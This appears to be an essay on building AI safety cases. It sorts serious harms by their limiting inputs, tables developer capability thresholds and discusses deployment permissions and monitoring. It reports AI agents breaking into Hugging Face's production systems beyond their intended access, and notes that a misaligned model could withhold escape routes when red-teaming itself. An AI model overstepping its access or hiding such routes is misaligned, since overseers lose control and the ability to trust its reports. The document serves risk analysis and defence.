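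The reply is strongest for inputs like these, where every step of the conversion is slow and several people could refuse. It is weaker where the developer might give the AI the input anyway. An AI can't buy an officer's authority, but a military that acts on the AI's advice without checking it has given the AI much of the same influence.

The lack of a market for an input only stops an AI from buying it. Nobody sells the right to change another company's code, for example, but OpenAI's agents still gained access to production systems at Hugging Face. For each input that money can't buy, a safety case has to consider whether the AI could get it through skill or persuasion.

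Visibility is not a fully reliable barrier, because someone has to notice the conversion and then stop it. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' activity had started three days earlier. At OpenAI, a monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to agents that were using the message board, but the staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. OpenAI believes its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would probably have been early enough, but the company wasn't running such a system on those tests.

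How quickly people need to react depends on how quickly the AI can use what it gains. Finding a theft of access after a week is soon enough if the AI needs a month to use that access, but if it can cause the harm within an hour, only a barrier to the conversion itself will help.

### What the argument has to bound

An acquisition-based claim sets a limit on what a system can earn, steal or receive as gifts. Because of conversion, the limit has to cover everything the system can reach from its endowment within the period considered, whatever form it takes. This is the set of bundles S(T) defined earlier, and working it out takes four steps:

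1. List the endowment, including compute, accounts, permissions and anything that other copies or earlier runs could pass on.
2. List the ways of turning each input into another. For each, estimate the lowest plausible cost, the shortest plausible time and the chance that someone would stop it.
3. Apply these conversions one after another, in every order, until the period runs out. The system may use money to buy compute, compute to steal an account, and the account to obtain more money.
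4. Check whether any of the resulting bundles covers a route to the harm.

The second step is the hardest to finish because, as with the list of routes, a single omission can invalidate the argument. In the outage example, a developer who had thought of bribery but not intrusion would have set the limit at $10,000 and believed the system was safe.

The third step can make the set very large. The developer can again simplify it by assuming the worst case, in which the system obtains every input that some conversion could plausibly provide. If the harm is still out of reach because no known conversion supplies enough fissile material in time, the argument doesn't depend on exact prices. If the harm is out of reach only because a bribe costs $15,000 and the system has $10,000, a cheaper insider or one successful theft would defeat the argument.

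## How do serious harms sort, and what evidence does each class need?

The table below sorts eight serious harms by what would stop a human group and what would stop an AI. The group is a few educated people with up to $1 million and no specialist or insider among them. The AI has the skills of the best models of late 2026 and whatever access its job gives it. The fourth column assumes that the AI can't acquire more than a total of $1 million worth of money, compute and labour in a year, which is fifty times the $20,000 in the earlier examples.

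| Harm | What stops the human group | What stops an AI acting alone | Does the limit exclude it? | Evidence needed instead, or as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon from self-produced material | Money | Money and a site | Yes | The lowest cost of any production process |
| Nuclear device from stolen material | The material | The material, and people to build the device | Partly | Guards, inventories and staff vetting |
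| Biological attack | Expertise | The lack of anyone to do the laboratory work | No | Laboratory trials with novices and experts; checks by suppliers |
| Remote attack on infrastructure | Expertise | Skill, if the target is well defended | No | Tests on defended systems, including how soon defenders notice |
| Sabotage of AI development from inside | A position at the developer | Nothing, if it already works there | No | Each agent's permissions; trials of code review and monitoring |
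| Training a model that rivals the best | Compute and money | Compute | Yes | Records of how the developer's own hardware is used |
| Running a large population of copies | Compute | Compute | Partly | How many copies the harm takes; how much hardware an AI could steal |
| Abuse of delegated military or financial authority | Authority | Nothing, if someone has delegated it | No | Limits on each power; how often people catch bad decisions |

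Stolen material is marked "partly" because the estimated cost of building a device from it ranges from a fraction of a million dollars to just under $10 million. Renting hardware for a year with $1 million would be enough to run about 57 to 114 copies of Qwen3.6-27B, so that budget could support a small group of copies but not a million.

### Three less obvious rows

A limit of $1 million doesn't exclude a biological attack. An AI can't do laboratory work by itself, but it needs only one capable helper, who might work for about $40,000 a year or for nothing. The main obstacle is finding someone both able and willing, and the limit does little to make that harder.

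Training a rival model is resource-gated only if the AI has no access to a leading developer's hardware. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and an agent that could misdirect 1 per cent of that would have $500 million worth. That may be enough to train a model some way behind the best, although such a large diversion would be hard to hide from anyone who kept proper records. The safety case therefore needs those records as well as an estimate of the agent's income.

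Financial authority is a form of access, because the money belongs to someone else. Suppose a company lets an agent release payments of up to $5 million each. Even if the agent has never earned or stolen any money, one payment can exceed the argument's limit on the agent's resources. If a person has to approve every payment, the agent can't spend any of the money on its own. The company's bank balance is the same in both cases, so the evidence has to show what the agent can spend without approval.

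### How developers' thresholds treat inputs

AI developers publish frameworks that set capability thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards. Many thresholds describe a person or group and what the model would add. This is close to relaxing one input at a time, because the description fixes what the person or group already has.

The main examples are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Karnofsky quotes a threshold from Google's 2024 framework.

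| Threshold | What the actor has | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High", biological and chemical | A basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, "Critical", biological and chemical | Expertise; or, in a second version, no human involvement at all | A highly dangerous new threat; or, with tools and equipment, the whole production cycle |
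| OpenAI, cyber tier 2 | A small organisation | Removal of the bottlenecks to larger operations |
| Anthropic, known weapons | A basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | The expertise of a world-leading specialist |
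| Google, 2024, biological | No expertise | Significant help in developing a known threat |

Most of these thresholds specify the actor's skill, and only one gives a budget. A "novice" could have $1,000 or $10 million, and we would learn more about the novice with $10 million from a test with volunteers in a well-stocked laboratory. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is easier to interpret because it assumes the team has money and trained staff and lacks only one thing.

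OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes cost in its general criteria. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it is "net new", meaning that existing tools couldn't produce the outcome at that scale, by that actor or for that cost. A model that made a known attack a hundred times cheaper could therefore create a net new risk without supplying new knowledge. Karnofsky's proposed tripwire for persuasion also uses cost, measuring how many people change their vote or take some other action per dollar spent.

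The sorting also depends on how much damage counts as severe. The *Preparedness Framework* sets the bar at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The NotPetya cyberattack, which did an estimated $10 billion of damage, would count as severe under the second definition but not the first. A lower bar includes routes that need fewer resources, so C falls even though the AI is the same.

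OpenAI treats scarce inputs as reassuring mainly for nuclear weapons. It cites the resources and classified knowledge required, and the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialised equipment. These are good reasons, but some don't apply when the material is stolen, so the two nuclear rows need separate arguments.

The ability to acquire resources is a small part of these frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* puts it under autonomous replication and adaptation, a "research category" that OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track as closely as biological or cyber risks. The newer document lists it as an example in the top tier for loss of control, where a model "can acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls most of those tiers exploratory.

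Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Money isn't one of the criteria. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where a system could manipulate how its successors are trained or the evidence about their safety. An early safety case could rest mostly on what the models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to need some combination of restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests of whether a model can carry out sabotage unnoticed, and evidence about its propensities.

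### Anthropic's June 2026 judgement

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed its threshold for known weapons ("CB-1") but not its threshold for novel weapons ("CB-2"). It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors".

The two statements are compatible because a model can help a team significantly without replacing the specialist the team lacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-funded team has a 2 per cent chance of success alone, 6 per cent with the model and 30 per cent with a leading specialist. The model triples the team's chance of success, but that is still only a fifth of what it would be with the specialist.

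Whether the model crossed the threshold depended a lot on the wording, which Anthropic had just changed. Anthropic added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help weapons development by "moderately resourced state programs", according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). It revised the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026, weeks before the Mythos 5 judgement. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a website that tracks changes in companies' terms, describes a shift from helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to replacing world-leading specialists. Under the older wording, significant help to well-resourced actors might have been enough to cross the threshold.

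Anthropic describes the revision as a clarification that better tracks the threat it is concerned about. This description has some merit, because the new wording identifies a limiting input, and testers can compare a team that has the model with one that has a specialist. The version in force since July is even more precise. It specifies a type of specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds, a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19, and a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

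But if a threshold is crossed only when a model removes the gate, risk can increase greatly without crossing it. In the invented example, a model could raise the team's chance of success from 2 per cent to 20 per cent and still help less than the specialist would. A developer should therefore report how much the model helps as well as whether it replaces the specialist.

Better-funded actors also require stronger safeguards. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends industry-wide safeguards that even well-resourced, well-staffed actors would be unlikely to bypass reliably. It doesn't promise to meet this standard alone, but it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more potential uses. A group with millions of dollars can pay people to search for ways past the safeguards, so the reason for the stronger standard applies to a model that significantly helps such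 groups even before it crosses the threshold.

### Several inputs at once

Most serious harms need several inputs, so assigning each harm to a single class could be called artificial. A novel weapon, for instance, takes money, trained staff, a laboratory and a specialist. But the limiting input depends on what the actor already has. Anthropic's well-resourced team has money and trained staff, so if it can also get a laboratory, it lacks only the specialist. If an actor lacks three inputs, the safety case can cite all three, and it is stronger if they are hard to get for unrelated reasons.

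The objection is more serious when a model helps a little at every stage. Suppose a project has three stages, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of success, so the whole project succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. If the model doubles the chance at each stage, the project succeeds 0.8 per cent of the time, eight times as often. Someone who tested the stages separately would see each one still fail 80 per cent of the time and would report three modest improvements.

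To detect this kind of increase, testers have to compare whole projects with and without the model, because sorting harms by class can't reveal it. Anthropic implies as much by referring to "end-to-end" work in its novel-weapons threshold. Such comparisons are expensive, and even Hong and colleagues' trial didn't cover a whole project.

### Limits that move

Any table like this goes out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in the *Preparedness Framework* that even without safeguards, its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Less than seventeen months later, it placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Before then, someone filling in the row on remote attacks might reasonably have named skill as the limit for an AI as well as for people.

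A developer can give each entry a date, an actor and a condition that would overturn it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* already has OpenAI record the foreseeable conditions under which its reason for accepting a risk may no longer hold. For self-produced fissile material, the condition might be a cheaper production process, which could take many years to appear. For delegated authority, it would be any change in the agent's permissions, which could happen the day the entry is written.

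The baseline should stay fixed, however. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with what they could do using the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. If a developer compared each model only with the previous one, five successive models that each raised a novice's chances by 20 per cent would all look like small steps, though together they would multiply those chances by about 2.5.

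A developer can also act before a test shows that a limit has gone. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

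Safety cases could use forecasts in the same way and treat a limit as gone from the earliest date it might plausibly fail. Developers would sometimes pay for safeguards before they needed them. But a developer that waits for a failed test may have none ready, and building them can take months.

### Routes that nobody has listed

Any list of routes may be incomplete, and this is harder to fix for AI systems than for most machines. Lee and colleagues explain that a traditional safety case assumes engineers have analysed all the hazards, but some of an AI model's behaviour appears only when developers test it in deployment-like conditions. An application can also depend on another company's model, which may change without notice.

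Some arguments don't need a complete list of routes to a harm. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, so an AI that can't get enough of it can't build a weapon by any route, including those that nobody has thought of. An argument about cost is much more fragile, because an unknown route could be cheaper. Where possible, a safety case should therefore rest on an input that every route requires.

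This works for only a few harms. Remote attacks and sabotage have no equivalent of fissile material, since almost any flaw or permission might be enough. It also doesn't settle which harms belong in the table. The eight rows above are the harms people have discussed most, and a capable AI might find one that isn't listed.

Developers can at least search harder for ways a model could get past its restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now uses teams of its strongest models to try to reach the internet from inside its research systems, escape security boundaries and contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. The models may find routes that people would miss. But a misaligned model could withhold the best one, so a search that finds nothing is only moderate evidence that no route exists.

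### Starting from the deployment

The last objection is that classifying harms by their limiting inputs is the wrong place to start. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from Apollo Research, argue that nobody yet understands well enough how an AI's capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. They propose managing three things outside the model, which decision-makers can act on now:

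- The deployment context is the AI system's intended use and the environment it works in. The deployer decides whether this is high-stakes, as critical infrastructure, the military and AI research are, and considers whether a failure could spread to connected systems.
- Affordances are the system's means of affecting the world. The deployer asks whether the task really needs each one, and what harm every action it enables could do.
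- Permissions are the authorisations to use those affordances. The deployer grants the minimum the task requires and weighs the benefits of any more against the loss of human oversight.

For example, a company might use an agent in its accounts department. The payment system is an affordance, and authority to release payments is a permission. The company could let the agent prepare payments and have a person release them. It then wouldn't have to predict the agent's goals, estimate its earning power or imagine every way of misusing the money.

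For sabotage and delegated authority, where the deployer supplies the dangerous input, this is a better starting point than the sorting. It also covers accidents. Stix and colleagues expect that AI systems would still malfunction occasionally even if researchers solved alignment. A malfunctioning agent with authority over payments could do great damage without trying to acquire anything, and a claim about what the agent can acquire wouldn't address that.

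The approach is weaker when someone other than the deployer controls what the AI can do. For example, nobody can withdraw permissions from a copy of an open-weight model running on a stranger's computer. The approach is also of little use when a person uses a model's advice to make a weapon, because the danger comes from the information the model provides, and it may have access to nothing but a chat window.

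A deployer also can't judge an affordance without knowing something about the model's capabilities. Internet access adds much more risk when a model can find new security flaws than when it can barely write a program. A list of affordances for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would have left out internet access, because OpenAI hadn't meant them to have any. *Managing frontier AI risk* concludes that isolation alone isn't enough for highly capable models. OpenAI now asks at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient for both the model's capabilities and its access. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and relies more on alignment and other controls as the models get broader access in deployment.

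These extra protections can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of compute. A developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to cut such costs. Stix and colleagues also expect economic and strategic pressures to push AI systems into higher-stakes work with wider permissions.

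The *Playbook* says society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough resources, affordances, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once misalignment or a malfunction triggers it. Its definition includes systems that "could independently acquire" these things. It advises deployers to plan for future systems that manipulate users into granting more affordances and permissions, but the agents at Hugging Face gained access through technical skill.

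The two methods are most useful together. A deployer can use Apollo's three headings to list what the accounts agent has on its first day, then use the sorting to identify which harms require only one more input. If the agent needs only a tired employee's approval to make a $5 million payment, the deployer should test how often that employee approves payments that ought to be refused.
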